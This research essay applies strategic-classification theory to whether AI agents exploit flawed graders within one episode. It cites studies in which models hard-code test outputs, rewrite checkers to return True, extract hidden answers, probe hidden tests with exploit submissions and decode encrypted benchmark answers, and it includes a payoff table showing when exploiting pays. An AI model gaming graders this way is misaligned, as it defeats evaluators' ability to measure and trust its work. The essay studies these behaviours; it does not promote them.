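# Whether reasoning agents best-respond to their graders within a single episode

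## Graders, best responses and why gradient training adapts slowly

Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning theory that studies decision rules whose subjects react to them. When banks lend by credit score or schools admit by formula, people who know the rule adjust whatever it measures. Theorists usually assume that people do this immediately and in the way that benefits them most. AI developers face a similar problem when they use a program to score a language model's work, because some models raise their scores by exploiting a flaw in the program instead of doing the task. If such a model responds to a new scoring program as quickly and as well as theorists assume people do, it will exploit a flaw on the first day of use. If it adapts only through slow training, the designer has some time to notice the flaw.

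An agent here is a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code as well as write text. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final submission. A grader is whatever turns the agent's work into a score. Anthropic's engineering guidance describes a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance. In programming, the usual grader is a set of unit tests, which are short checks that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the right answers. A grader can also be a game engine that reports the result, a second model acting as judge, or a person with a marking sheet.

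A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that developers adjust in training and that stay fixed during an episode. The weights determine a policy, a mapping from what the agent has seen so far to what it does next. The mapping usually involves chance, so one prompt can lead to different submissions. In reinforcement learning, developers let the model attempt many tasks, score the attempts with a grader, and make a gradient update, a small change to the weights that makes rewarded behaviour slightly more likely in later episodes. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.

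A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues explain in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that developers train such models with a reinforcement learning procedure that searches for chains of thought likely to end in a high-scoring answer. Gradient updates change the model's behaviour between episodes. Within an episode, the model can also read a file or reason its way to a new plan and act differently without any change to its weights. This is called in-context adaptation.

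### What special-casing a test looks like

Suppose a task asks for a function that squares a number, and the unit tests check only that `square(3)` gives 9 and `square(5)` gives 25. The honest solution is a single line, `return n * n`. This also passes:

```python
def square(n):
    if n == 3:
        return 9
    if n == 5:
        return 25
    return 0
```

`square(4)` returns 0, but no test checks it. Programmers call this special-casing the tests. It is a simple exploit, an action that raises the score by using a flaw in the grader or the environment (here, too few tests) without doing the intended task.

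Real models write the same kind of code. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reproduces a model's answer to a grid-colouring problem. The code returns 3, 6 and 580986 for three particular grid sizes, and 0 for every other. The prompt showed the example cases and asked for code that "should pass" them, so the model had all the information it needed for the exploit before it started writing code.

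### The agent that strategic classification assumes

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school that wants to admit promising students. The number of books in the parents' household correlates strongly with success at school, so in theory it is a good admission criterion. But books are cheap, and parents who know the criterion can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

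"Strategic Classification" models classification as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects each candidate. Contestant, who represents the candidates, sees the rule and may alter a candidate's features before Jury applies it, at a cost that both players know. Contestant's best response is the lowest-cost alteration that gets the candidate accepted, or no alteration if that would cost more than acceptance is worth. Jury wants its verdicts to be correct for the candidates' original features. Because Jury moves first and cannot change the rule afterwards, it can predict how Contestant would respond to each possible rule and choose accordingly.

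In this game, Contestant finds the profitable alteration without searching or failing first, and the game ends after one round. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) identifies exact knowledge of the classifier as a key assumption throughout the literature, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the common formulation as one in which Contestant always best-responds.

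The standard assumption that people best-respond to a scoring rule is doubtful. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, point out that perfect responders would either stop exactly at the threshold or not move at all, so scores should jump there. Lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans, yet a 2003 set of American credit scores shows no jump at 620. They propose instead that people respond to a slightly wrong picture of the rule. They also report an exception: scores in New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass marks until about 2012, because the teachers grading the exams raised scores that fell just short. Those teachers knew the rule exactly and could set the score directly. An AI agent with the test file open and permission to edit it is in much the same position, so the standard assumption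 might fit some agents better than it ever fitted borrowers or students.

### Why a policy in training is not that agent

Reinforcement learning also pushes behaviour towards whatever the grader rewards, but through a different process that can be slow, as a small example shows.

In a simple example, a policy has one adjustable number, z. In each episode it uses an exploit with probability p = sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and otherwise does honest work. The exploit earns a reward of 1.0, while honest work earns 0.6 on average because some attempts fail. The expected reward is then 0.6 + 0.4p, and its slope with respect to z is 0.4p(1 − p). With a learning rate of 0.1, each update adds 0.04p(1 − p) to z.

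Let p start at 0.001, which puts z at about −6.9. The first update adds 0.00004 to z and moves p from 0.001 to 0.00100004. For the exploit to become as likely as honest work, z has to climb to 0. Since 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 2 + e^z + e^(−z), one can integrate over z to count the steps:

steps ≈ (1/0.04) × (999 + 2 × 6.9) ≈ 25,300

Exact gradient ascent needs about 25,000 updates to raise the exploit's probability from 0.001 to 0.5. The rise from 0.001 to 0.01 takes about 22,600 of them, the rise to 0.1 takes about 2,400 more, and the rise from there to 0.5 takes only about 330. The number of updates is roughly one divided by the product of the learning rate, the reward gap and the starting probability, so an exploit that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as many.

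Adaptation is slow because of the factor p in the slope. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form for any number of actions: the slope for an action equals its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. An action that the policy hardly ever takes is therefore hardly reinforced, however high its reward. A second-best action with a reward close to the best slows adaptation further. In one of the paper's examples, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the best action starts with a probability of 0.05 and the runner-up with 0.01, the policy gets close to the optimum within about 100 updates. If those two probabilities are swapped, the policy first drifts towards the runner-up and needs around 7,000 updates to get away from it. Honest work that scores nearly as well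 as an exploit could delay a policy's shift to the exploit in the same way. The worst cases are far slower for tasks with many steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs problems in which the number of updates is the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with how far ahead the rewards reach.

All of these results assume the learner has the exact gradient, which reflects the payoff even of actions that no episode has contained. Actual training has only the attempts that the model happened to make. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide warns developers that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve through this kind of training. The same is true of exploits, which a person or a sampled attempt must first find by chance.

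An agent that opens the scoring code and sees that one action scores 1.0 and the other about 0.6 can pick the higher-scoring one. It can use this exploit in its first episode, without any change to its weights.

Training also differs from Contestant because it fits the policy to all past graders together. Suppose an exploit earns 1 on one grader in ten and 0 on the rest, while honest work earns 0.6 on every grader. The exploit averages 0.1, so if the policy cannot tell the graders apart, training will remove the exploit. Contestant would use it only on the one weak grader. A real policy can tell graders apart to some extent, because its behaviour depends on the prompt. With enough episodes, training can produce one habit for tasks with visible tests and another for tasks without them, though both habits still come from past graders.

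### How far the example carries over

The figure of 25,000 is not a forecast for any real model, because developers sample many attempts per update and rescale the rewards, which both speed up the early phase a great deal. In the default set-up of Deng and colleagues, each update draws on 256 attempts, 16 on each of 16 problems. If every attempt had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the exploit, about 23% of updates would include at least one. Their training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the others on the same problem and divides the difference by the spread of the scores. A single exploit alongside fifteen honest attempts with equal scores gets a signal of about 3.9 on that scale, and would get the same signal if the reward gap were 0.04 instead of 0.4.

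Measured times are accordingly in the tens or hundreds of updates. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers at the AI company Prime Intellect asked a small model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a single word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories at first and reached half of them after 18 updates. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 updates. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and was at 47.7% after 100 updates, still climbing. As in the toy example, the word stayed rare for a long stretch and then spread quickly, and rarer words generally took longer. But the time was not strictly proportional to rarity, as it was in the toy example. Copper was five times rarer than midnight and took two and a half times as long.

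Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs on realistic programming problems with a known loophole, and defined the onset of hacking as the first update at which at least half the attempts exploit it. One policy with a higher exploit rate before training reached onset later than another with a lower rate, so even the order in which policies start hacking can differ from what their initial exploit rates suggest. Onset also depended on the order of the problems and the learning rate, and it varied between runs with identical settings. More attempts per problem tended to lead to earlier onset, as expected if finding the exploit is the slow part.

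Sometimes training never finds an available exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another, and let them rewrite both. Only two models learned to exploit this through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the models that had not to imitate about 15,600 worked solutions, 1.2% of which happened to contain an exploit, before applying reinforcement learning again. Several now learned the exploit within about 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up using it in 96% of its answers, though Llama 3.1-8B still did not learn it. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI planted 26 kinds of flaw and found that the Qwen 3 models learned to exploit them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them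 to look for exploits.

The prompt also made a large difference in another experiment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four models on programming tasks with three known loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them under most settings. In other runs, the prompt left out the description, and the models were first trained on some 70,000 synthetic documents about the loopholes. Two of the models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, then never learned to use them, but did when a configuration mistake gave them both the documents and the prompt description. Each condition had only two or three runs per model, and one arose by mistake, so the comparison should be treated with caution. Still, training on the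 documents was not enough for these two models to learn to use the loopholes without a description in the prompt. That is roughly what one would expect if reading about an exploit during an episode can replace the slow search for it.

### Response or replay

None of this establishes what a reasoning model does the first time a weak grader scores it. Deng and colleagues, for instance, switched off their models' reasoning mode, so their runs show how models learn exploits through training with little help from reasoning.

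Khalifa and colleagues collected worked solutions for Countdown-Code from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that they used without further training. Occasionally, when o4-mini could not find a solution, it rewrote the checker or made it return "True". By a rough count from their rounded totals, it did this in about a third of the attempts in which it failed to solve the puzzle honestly. Perhaps this was a best response, in which o4-mini read the checker, worked out that a rewritten one would pass, and acted on that. But OpenAI had trained it before release, very possibly on coding tasks with flaws of their own, so it may already have had a habit of editing the test when stuck. Baker and colleagues saw such a habit form during the training of a frontier reasoning model. Once the model had found an exploit that ended the program before all the tests had run, the exploit spread to nearly every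 training environment. A model with that history would exploit a new grader in its first episode, and from the outside this would look like a best response.

The question concerns an agent with frozen weights that faces a grader it never met in training and sees as much of that grader as the setting allows. The agent is doing what Contestant does if the action that scores highest with this grader becomes the likely one before the episode ends, and a different grader would have made a different action likely. If it uses the same trick whether or not the trick raises its score here, it is repeating what it learned in training. If the response comes from reasoning, it should weaken when the model reasons less.

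An intermediate case is that training might teach a model the skill of responding to graders. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on contest programming with a flawed set of tests. At intervals, they asked the models whether fixed solutions were correct, whether the tests would accept them, and why the tests would accept any wrong ones. The models got better first at judging correctness, then at predicting the tests' verdicts, then at reasoning about exploits, all before exploits became frequent. On one sorting task, the model wrote an honest solution after 20 updates. After 140, it submitted an object that counts as equal to anything, and it noted in its reasoning that this did not sort the list but would pass the tests. A model that can predict an unfamiliar grader in this way learned to do so over thousands of episodes,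 but it can use the ability within a single one. When the researchers changed the grader, the models shifted to whichever flaws still earned reward. In some of those experiments, however, the grader changed partway through training, so gradient updates could have caused part of the shift. Isolating what the agent does within an episode requires changing the grader after the updates have stopped.

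## State the best response that the grader invites

To judge whether an agent best-responds to a grader, researchers should work out what the best response would be and write it down before the first episode. If they watch an agent edit a test file and only then explain why the edit was rational, they have not tested whether the agent best-responds, because nearly any behaviour looks rational when the observer can choose the agent's motives afterwards.

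### The formula and its terms

In the standard model, as Jagadeesan and colleagues write it, a person with features x chooses new features x′ so as to maximise

γ f(x′) − c(x, x′)

The function f(x′) equals 1 if the decision rule accepts x′ and 0 otherwise, γ is the value of acceptance, and c(x, x′) is the cost of changing x into x′. Leaving x unchanged has zero cost, so a person who maximises γf(x′) − c(x, x′) never makes a change whose cost exceeds γ.

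For an AI agent, x′ becomes whatever the agent does and submits, and f becomes the grader's verdict. The formula then needs two adjustments. People in the standard model know whether a given x′ will pass, but an agent often does not, so a probability has to replace the verdict. And part of the cost has nothing to do with effort. Developers train models to follow instructions and to avoid deception, which makes some actions less likely even when they would pass. For an action a, the payoff becomes

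U(a) = γ p(a) − e(a) − n(a)

where p(a) is the chance that the action earns a pass, e(a) is the effort it takes, and n(a) is the norm cost, the cost of acting against instructions or norms.

The value γ represents how strongly the model's behaviour leans towards passing, not an actual payment. Multiplying every term by the same positive number leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so one can set γ to 10 and express the other terms in the same units. Effort means generated text, tool calls and time. If the developer limits or penalises these, effort counts against an action; if not, e(a) may be close to zero.

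An agent acts on the chance of success it believes it has, which may differ from the true one. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models, with their reasoning switched off, a series of nine coding contracts that each paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure. They picked the contracts so that the model had an even chance of being able to do each one. Every model overestimated its chances, even after seeing itself fail, but its decisions to accept or decline were consistent with maximising expected utility given those estimates. It is therefore worth asking the agent for its estimate in advance and writing down two predictions, one from the true probability and one from the estimate.

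### An easy task and a hard one

Suppose a pass adds 10 to the agent's payoff and each unit of effort subtracts 1. On an easy task, honest work succeeds 90% of the time and takes 3 units of effort. On a hard task, it succeeds 30% of the time and takes 6. The grader has the same flaw on both tasks. Exploiting it always earns a pass and takes 1 unit of effort, but it violates a norm, which subtracts another 5. The agent can also report that it could not do the task, for a payoff of 0.

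| Action | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 | 0.3 × 10 − 6 = −3 |
| Exploit | 10 − 1 − 5 = 4 | 10 − 1 − 5 = 4 |
| Report failure | 0 | 0 |

The best response is honest work on the easy task and the exploit on the hard one. The agent, the flaw and the penalty for breaking the norm are the same in both cases, but honest work is a worse option on the hard task. A developer who tested the grader only on easy tasks would see an honest agent and might conclude that it had no inclination to exploit anything. Consistent with this pattern, o4-mini rewrote the checker in Countdown-Code after failing to find a solution, and several experiments have measured higher exploit rates on harder tasks.

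The switch depends on the norm cost n, because the exploit nets 9 − n. If n is below 3, the agent exploits both tasks. If n is between 3 and 9, it exploits only the hard one. If n is above 9, it exploits neither and reports failure on the hard one. The switch also depends on the chance that the exploit works. If a second set of tests caught the exploit half the time, the exploit would net 5 − 6 = −1, and the same agent would report failure.

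Overconfidence can make an agent look more honest than it would if it knew its true odds of success. Suppose the norm cost is 7, so the exploit nets 2. Honest work on the hard task nets −3 on average, but an agent that believes it will succeed 85% of the time expects 2.5. It would therefore choose honest work and probably fail, without using the exploit.

### What best response looks like in the scores

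The formula also determines how scores are distributed across a population. Suppose applicants need 60 points, each extra point takes effort worth 0.5, and passing is worth 10. Anyone who starts between 40 and 60 gains by moving up to exactly 60, because the effort is worth less than 10 and further points bring no benefit. Everyone below 40 stays put. The final scores therefore cluster at 60, with none between 40 and 60, and nobody has wasted any effort. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that these features are hard to get rid of. Differences in how much effort people need change who moves but not where they stop. If people respond only approximately, some go past the pass mark, but still nobody who moves stops short of it.

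If an AI agent best-responds to a grader that requires its program to pass all ten tests, it should rarely submit one that passes only nine. An honest programmer also keeps working until the last test passes, so many perfect scores are weak evidence of best response. The jump from few submissions at nine to many at ten comes from the all-or-nothing grading. If the score rises with every test passed, there is no threshold to stop at, and a smooth spread of scores does not count against best response.

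How sparingly an agent exploits is more informative. An agent that exploits should change only what it must to pass, and among exploits that score equally it should choose the one that violates norms least. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven models small Python tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass them all. Five of the models exploited this, in 467 of their 600 episodes. The prompt forbade them to modify the test file, and in all but 27 of those 467 episodes they left it alone and made their own code fit the bad test. On a binary search task, Gemini 3.6 Flash made about the smallest change that could pass. It kept a correct algorithm and added one line that returned the wrong answer only for the exact input in the bad test.

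People mostly respond less exactly. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite restaurant ratings on Yelp, as well as the credit scores that show no jump at 620. Yelp rounds averages to the nearest half star, extra stars bring customers, and owners can post fake reviews, yet the ratings do not bunch at the points where averages start to round up. The jumps in New York's exam scores disappeared once reforms stopped teachers from adjusting the marks, though students still had a strong reason to reach the cutoff. In a field experiment in Kenya, an app paid participants if it guessed that they were high earners. Participants who saw the rule's exact weights mostly changed their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see the weights often moved in the wrong direction.

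People may still be trying to best-respond but be unable to control their scores exactly. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model of noisy response, in which each person perceives the rule's parameters θ as θ + η, where η is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and best-responds to the perceived rule. If the pass mark is 60, an applicant who thinks it is 57 stops at 57 and fails, while one who thinks it is 64 passes with four points more than needed. The spike at 60 spreads into a hump and the empty stretch fills in, but the standard picture returns as σ shrinks towards zero. Nobody spends more than a pass is worth, because the error is in the perceived rule and not in the action.

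σ is near zero for an agent that has the test file open and larger for one that has to guess at hidden tests. The mean-zero assumption may not hold, because Barkan and colleagues found that nearly all errors were optimistic, and such errors do not average out.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of possible behaviours, wrongly assuming perfect response leads a designer to set the strictest pass mark, which places the greatest burden on people who deserved to pass anyway. Also, if even a small fraction of people never react, a designer who keeps refitting the pass mark to the latest data never settles on one. Only people who did not react then score just below the mark, so lowering it seems harmless until the others respond to the new mark. Developers who grade several models may well face such a mixed population. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, two Claude models never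 exploited the bad test in 240 episodes.

### When the agent cannot see the rule

Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, compared language models with the theory. They trained a scoring rule for each of five settings and simulated 1,000 applicants in each. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advised every applicant on how to divide effort among features such as education or income, weighing the effort against the benefit. The models could not see the rule, whereas the theoretical applicant responded to a linear approximation of it. The average gains in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

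| Setting | Theory | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |
| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Personal income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Loan approval | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the theoretical model may still be a reasonable proxy for people who follow such advice. That seems roughly fair for average gains in the first four settings, although GPT-4.1 fell 41% short of the theoretical gain in hiring and GPT-5 fell 39% short in personal income. It is wrong for loan approval, where the best of the three models achieved about a tenth of the theoretical gain.

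The effort figures suggest why. Under the loan rule, the theoretical applicant put most of its effort into taking out more real-estate loans and even lowered its income slightly. All three models instead recommended a higher income and a lower debt ratio, which is sensible advice for a borrower but almost useless under that rule. In the public assistance setting, where it is easy to guess that a lower income helps an applicant qualify, the models put most of their effort where the theoretical applicant did. They came close to the best response when the rule matched common sense and missed it when the rule was odd, as flaws in graders usually are.

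Similar gains can come from different behaviour. In hiring, the theoretical applicant put nearly all their effort into computer skills, while GPT-4o divided most of its effort about evenly between computer skills and education. Because the rule was linear, the theory also prescribed the same effort for every applicant, but the models varied their advice from person to person. GPT-5's gain in hiring exceeds the theoretical one, which is possible because the theoretical applicant maximises gain net of effort. Recommending more effort than the gain is worth can raise the score but falls short of a best response, and Xie and colleagues note that the models sometimes did this.

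### Qualities that the grader does not measure

A grader can distort honest work as well as invite exploits. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, borrow a result from the economics of employment: workers paid for what their employer can measure neglect the rest. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its output, each with diminishing returns. A number λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's behaviour that follows the grader instead of the designer's own values. If the designer values a quality at w and the grader rewards it at r, the agent acts as if its weight were λr + (1 − λ)w. If the grader does not measure the quality, the weight is only (1 − λ)w.

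Suppose code has two qualities, correctness on the tests and readability, and the grader measures only correctness. Let every w and r equal 1, let λ be 0.5, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it, with 100 units of effort available. The designer would like the agent to spend 50 units on each. The agent's weights are 1 for correctness and 0.5 for readability. Because of the square roots, its best split is proportional to the squares of these weights, so it spends 80 units on correctness and 20 on readability. Total quality falls from 14.1 to 13.4. At λ = 0.9, the split is about 99 to 1, and total quality falls to 10.9.

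Wang and Huang prove the general result that whenever λ is above zero, the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than the designer would want. They call this an equilibrium rather than a correctable bug. They also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent has. Ten tools form 45 pairs, each pair can fail in its own way, and evaluation budgets rarely grow as fast as the number of pairs.

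The theorem follows from its assumptions. The assumptions that output has more than one quality and that effort is finite are innocuous, but the one about measurement is stronger than it looks. The proof needs a grader that gives some qualities no weight at all. Wang and Huang describe this assumption as the claim that a grader reports fewer numbers than there are qualities, but a single score that weighted every quality exactly as the designer does would also fit that description, and it would distort nothing, since r would equal w throughout. Real graders often do ignore some qualities, but this has to be established for each grader and does not follow from finiteness. Wang and Huang concede that the neglect is milder when qualities come together, as when careful reasoning improves both correctness and clarity.

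Wang and Huang also assume that the agent is effectively optimised, meaning that its effort responds to the structure of the evaluation. They argue that denying this means denying that alignment training works at all. But training can work over thousands of episodes without the agent, its weights now frozen, redistributing its effort when it meets a new grader. An agent trained on tests that ignore readability may write unreadable code for a grader that rewards readability. In Wang and Huang's terms, its λ is high, but the r in its formula belongs to the grader it was trained on. Their equations also require the agent to maximise, which is a stronger condition than responding to an incentive.

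One possible test comes from economists, who use it on shoppers. If someone buys bundle A when B was affordable, they should not buy B on another day when A would have been strictly cheaper. Choices fit the maximisation of some utility function if and only if they never break this rule, directly or through a chain of comparisons. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reviews what such tests have found for language models. GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 for consistency, but with only two goods and few budgets. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) applies the four axioms of expected-utility theory, and by Andrews's account it found widespread violations, though fewer when models reasoned more. Passing such tests would show that the agent maximises something, but not whether the grader's score is part of what it maximises, because, as Andrews stresses, many different utility functions can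 fit the same choices.

More reasoning does not always bring more consistency. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each question about 30 times and split their errors into a consistent part and a random part. On coding tasks graded by unit tests, attempts with more actions than usual for the same task had a larger random share of error, although their scores were about the same. Allowing more reasoning reduced the random share a little, but much less than long attempts raised it. The models were from 2025 and the tasks had no planted flaw, so the result gives little evidence about an agent with an obvious exploit in front of it. It is still a reason to replace the prediction "the agent will exploit this grader", which is too strong, with a frequency that can be checked, such as "the agent will exploit this grader in most episodes".

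Ozer and Nti found that responsiveness also differs between models. In half of their episodes, the prompt announced that a human auditor would review every file change, which should make an exploit less attractive to an agent that weighs costs and benefits. With the announcement, Kimi K3 exploited the test in 26 of 60 episodes, down from 57 of 60 without it, and GPT-5.6's exploit rate fell from 97% to 75%. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus barely changed, although when they did exploit the test, they considered detection far more often in their reasoning. The planned statistical test, which pooled the first five models, missed significance. Only some agents seem to be "effectively optimised", and only with respect to some incentives, so this needs checking each time.

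### Fix the norm cost in advance

The norm cost is the term most open to abuse, because one can choose its value after seeing what the agent did. If one says that it was 5 when the agent exploits the grader and 12 when it does not, the formula fits any behaviour and so predicts nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove an extreme version of this problem, that any behaviour is compatible with any goal if one may choose freely how the agent gets from its goal to its actions. An agent that always edits the test file might want to edit tests and always act on that desire, or it might hate editing tests and always do the opposite of what it wants. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help, because absurd explanations like these are about as simple as any.

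Asking a model what it would do is a poor way to estimate its norm cost. Ozer and Nti put 200 workplace dilemmas to each model before the coding tasks. GPT-5.6 never chose the shortcut in the dilemmas, but it then exploited the bad test in 103 of 120 episodes. A model's norm cost can also vary. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) used everyday dilemmas and varied how much honesty would lose someone, for instance a raise of anything from $1,000 to $100,000. Models tended to recommend honesty less often as the loss grew, roughly as a finite norm cost would predict. But they recommended it more often when they reasoned first, so the same model may have a higher norm cost at high reasoning effort. These were only recommendations, and Ozer and Nti's result shows that a model's answers can differ from its actions.

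Wording matters even more. In a follow-up experiment, Ozer and Nti added an instruction saying that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. The prompt still made passing all tests the condition for acceptance, yet no model exploited the bad test in 280 episodes. The instruction may have raised the norm cost, or it may have made an honest report worth more than zero. The experiment cannot separate these effects, so an estimate of n fitted to such data combines both.

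The remaining step is to estimate the norm cost, n, from behaviour on one set of tasks and hold it fixed for the next, with the prompt and reasoning effort unchanged. The agent in the earlier example exploits the hard task but not the easy one, so its norm cost lies between 3 and 9. Suppose it then gets a task of medium difficulty, where honest work succeeds 60% of the time at a cost of 4 and so nets 2. If it works honestly there, the exploit must net less than 2, so n must be above 7. That narrows the range to between 7 and 9, which gives testable predictions. The agent should work honestly on any new task where honest work nets more than 2, and should exploit the same flaw wherever honest work nets less than 0. If it mostly does otherwise, one should give up the claim that it best-responds rather than adjust n again.

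## Find out what the agent can learn about its grader during the episode

An agent can only best-respond to a rule that it knows. In the payoff formula, p(a) is the chance that an action earns a pass, and an agent with no idea of what the grader checks can do little better than guess that chance. So to predict what an agent will do, an evaluator first has to work out how much the agent can learn about the grader between the prompt and the final submission. The agent may be able to read the grader's code, or to submit work, look at the score and try again. If it can do neither, it can rely on what it knows from training about how people usually build graders. Researchers documented all of these in 2026, and what the agents learned ranged from the exact answer to a firm but false belief that a particular check was turned on.

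### Reading the grader

Reading the grader gives an agent the most exact knowledge of it. An agent that can open its checker, as o4-mini could in Countdown-Code, can tell in advance whether a given change would pass, so p(a) is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every action.

Predictions are harder to make when the designer thinks the grader is hidden but the agent can reach it. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks. On one of them, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. This is even more useful than knowing the grading rule, because if the grader checks only the answer, an agent that has the answer doesn't need to understand how the grader works.

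Sometimes the agent can find a solution without getting past a barrier. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an audit by Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. The audit covered 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems. The auditor, itself a model, classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of deriving one. An engineer would look for an existing fix too, so some of these attempts may have been ordinary diligence. In either case, the retrieved solution gave the agent exact knowledge of what would pass.

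An agent that reads about its grader gets exact information only about what it reads. If it opens the test file, it knows the tests but not whether a person will also look at the code. If it reads a published description of a benchmark, it knows how the designers meant to score it, but the team running the benchmark may have set it up differently.

### Probing it with submissions

An agent that cannot open the grader but may submit more than once can learn from its scores, at a speed that depends on how much information each score gives. Suppose a grader holds the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions and reports how many the agent got right. The agent can submit anything, then change one answer at a time and see whether the total rises or falls. After 20 submissions it knows every answer, even if it understood none of the questions. If the grader reports only whether all 20 are right, the same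 agent could need as many as 2²⁰ submissions, or about a million. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced strategic classification, made the general point that outsiders can often learn a secret rule from its decisions.

An agent can learn more about its grader by submitting a program than by submitting a list of answers, because the grader has to run the program, and a program that runs close to the tests may be able to read them. On another of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden test suite. The model used these submissions to get information rather than a score, and one such submission can reveal more about the tests than thousands of honest ones.

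METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure. METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, which is beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for several of the informative long tasks, which implies that METR flagged every attempt at them. This fits the earlier example in which the exploit became the best response once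 honest work was unlikely to succeed, although METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect the rate of cheating.

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, is a useful contrast because its designers thought hard about what an agent can find out. The agent has to rewrite an entire program without seeing its source code, which in some cases would take a human engineer months. Rogero quotes a METR report on an early version, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried an exploit in about 80% of its runs, using elaborate methods to try to steal the grading material from the testing software. Rogero does not say how many of these exploits worked.

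Epoch AI says that in the current version, the agent can run the original program on any input and see the output, but cannot open the program. It also has documentation, a set of visible tests, and a tool that scores its code on those tests without ending the session. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the agent's version gives exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the hidden ones.

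An agent in this position knows nearly everything about the grading rule, including that outputs must match exactly, and it can find the right output for any input by running the original program. It lacks only the list of hidden inputs, but not having that list changes its best response. A program that merely stores the answers to the visible tests would pass about two-thirds of all tests on average, and would earn nothing under the all-or-nothing criterion. Wrapping the original program would also fail, because Epoch AI copies the agent's code to a separate environment for scoring, and the original is not there. If these barriers hold, the agent is most likely to pass by writing a program that works. So an evaluator should not assume that an agent with a lot of information about its grader will exploit it, because the agent may still lack information that the exploit needs.

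Epoch AI also explicitly instructed agents to cheat, and none succeeded against the current set-up. This is evidence about the true p(a) for exploits, but a fresh agent does not have that evidence. If it wrongly believes it can reach the scoring software, it may still spend hours trying. Agents' beliefs about the grader therefore affect how often they attempt exploits, while how often they succeed depends much more on the grader itself.

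### Guessing from prior knowledge

An agent that can neither read nor probe its grader still has a good deal of information about graders in general, because language models learn from text that includes public test collections, papers about benchmarks, and discussions of how to score AI systems.

The clearest case involves BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. According to Rogero's account of a March 2026 Anthropic report, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes inferred from a question that it was taking a test, then identified which one. It searched the internet for the answers, which were available in encoded form, and tried to decode them. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones in independent runs.

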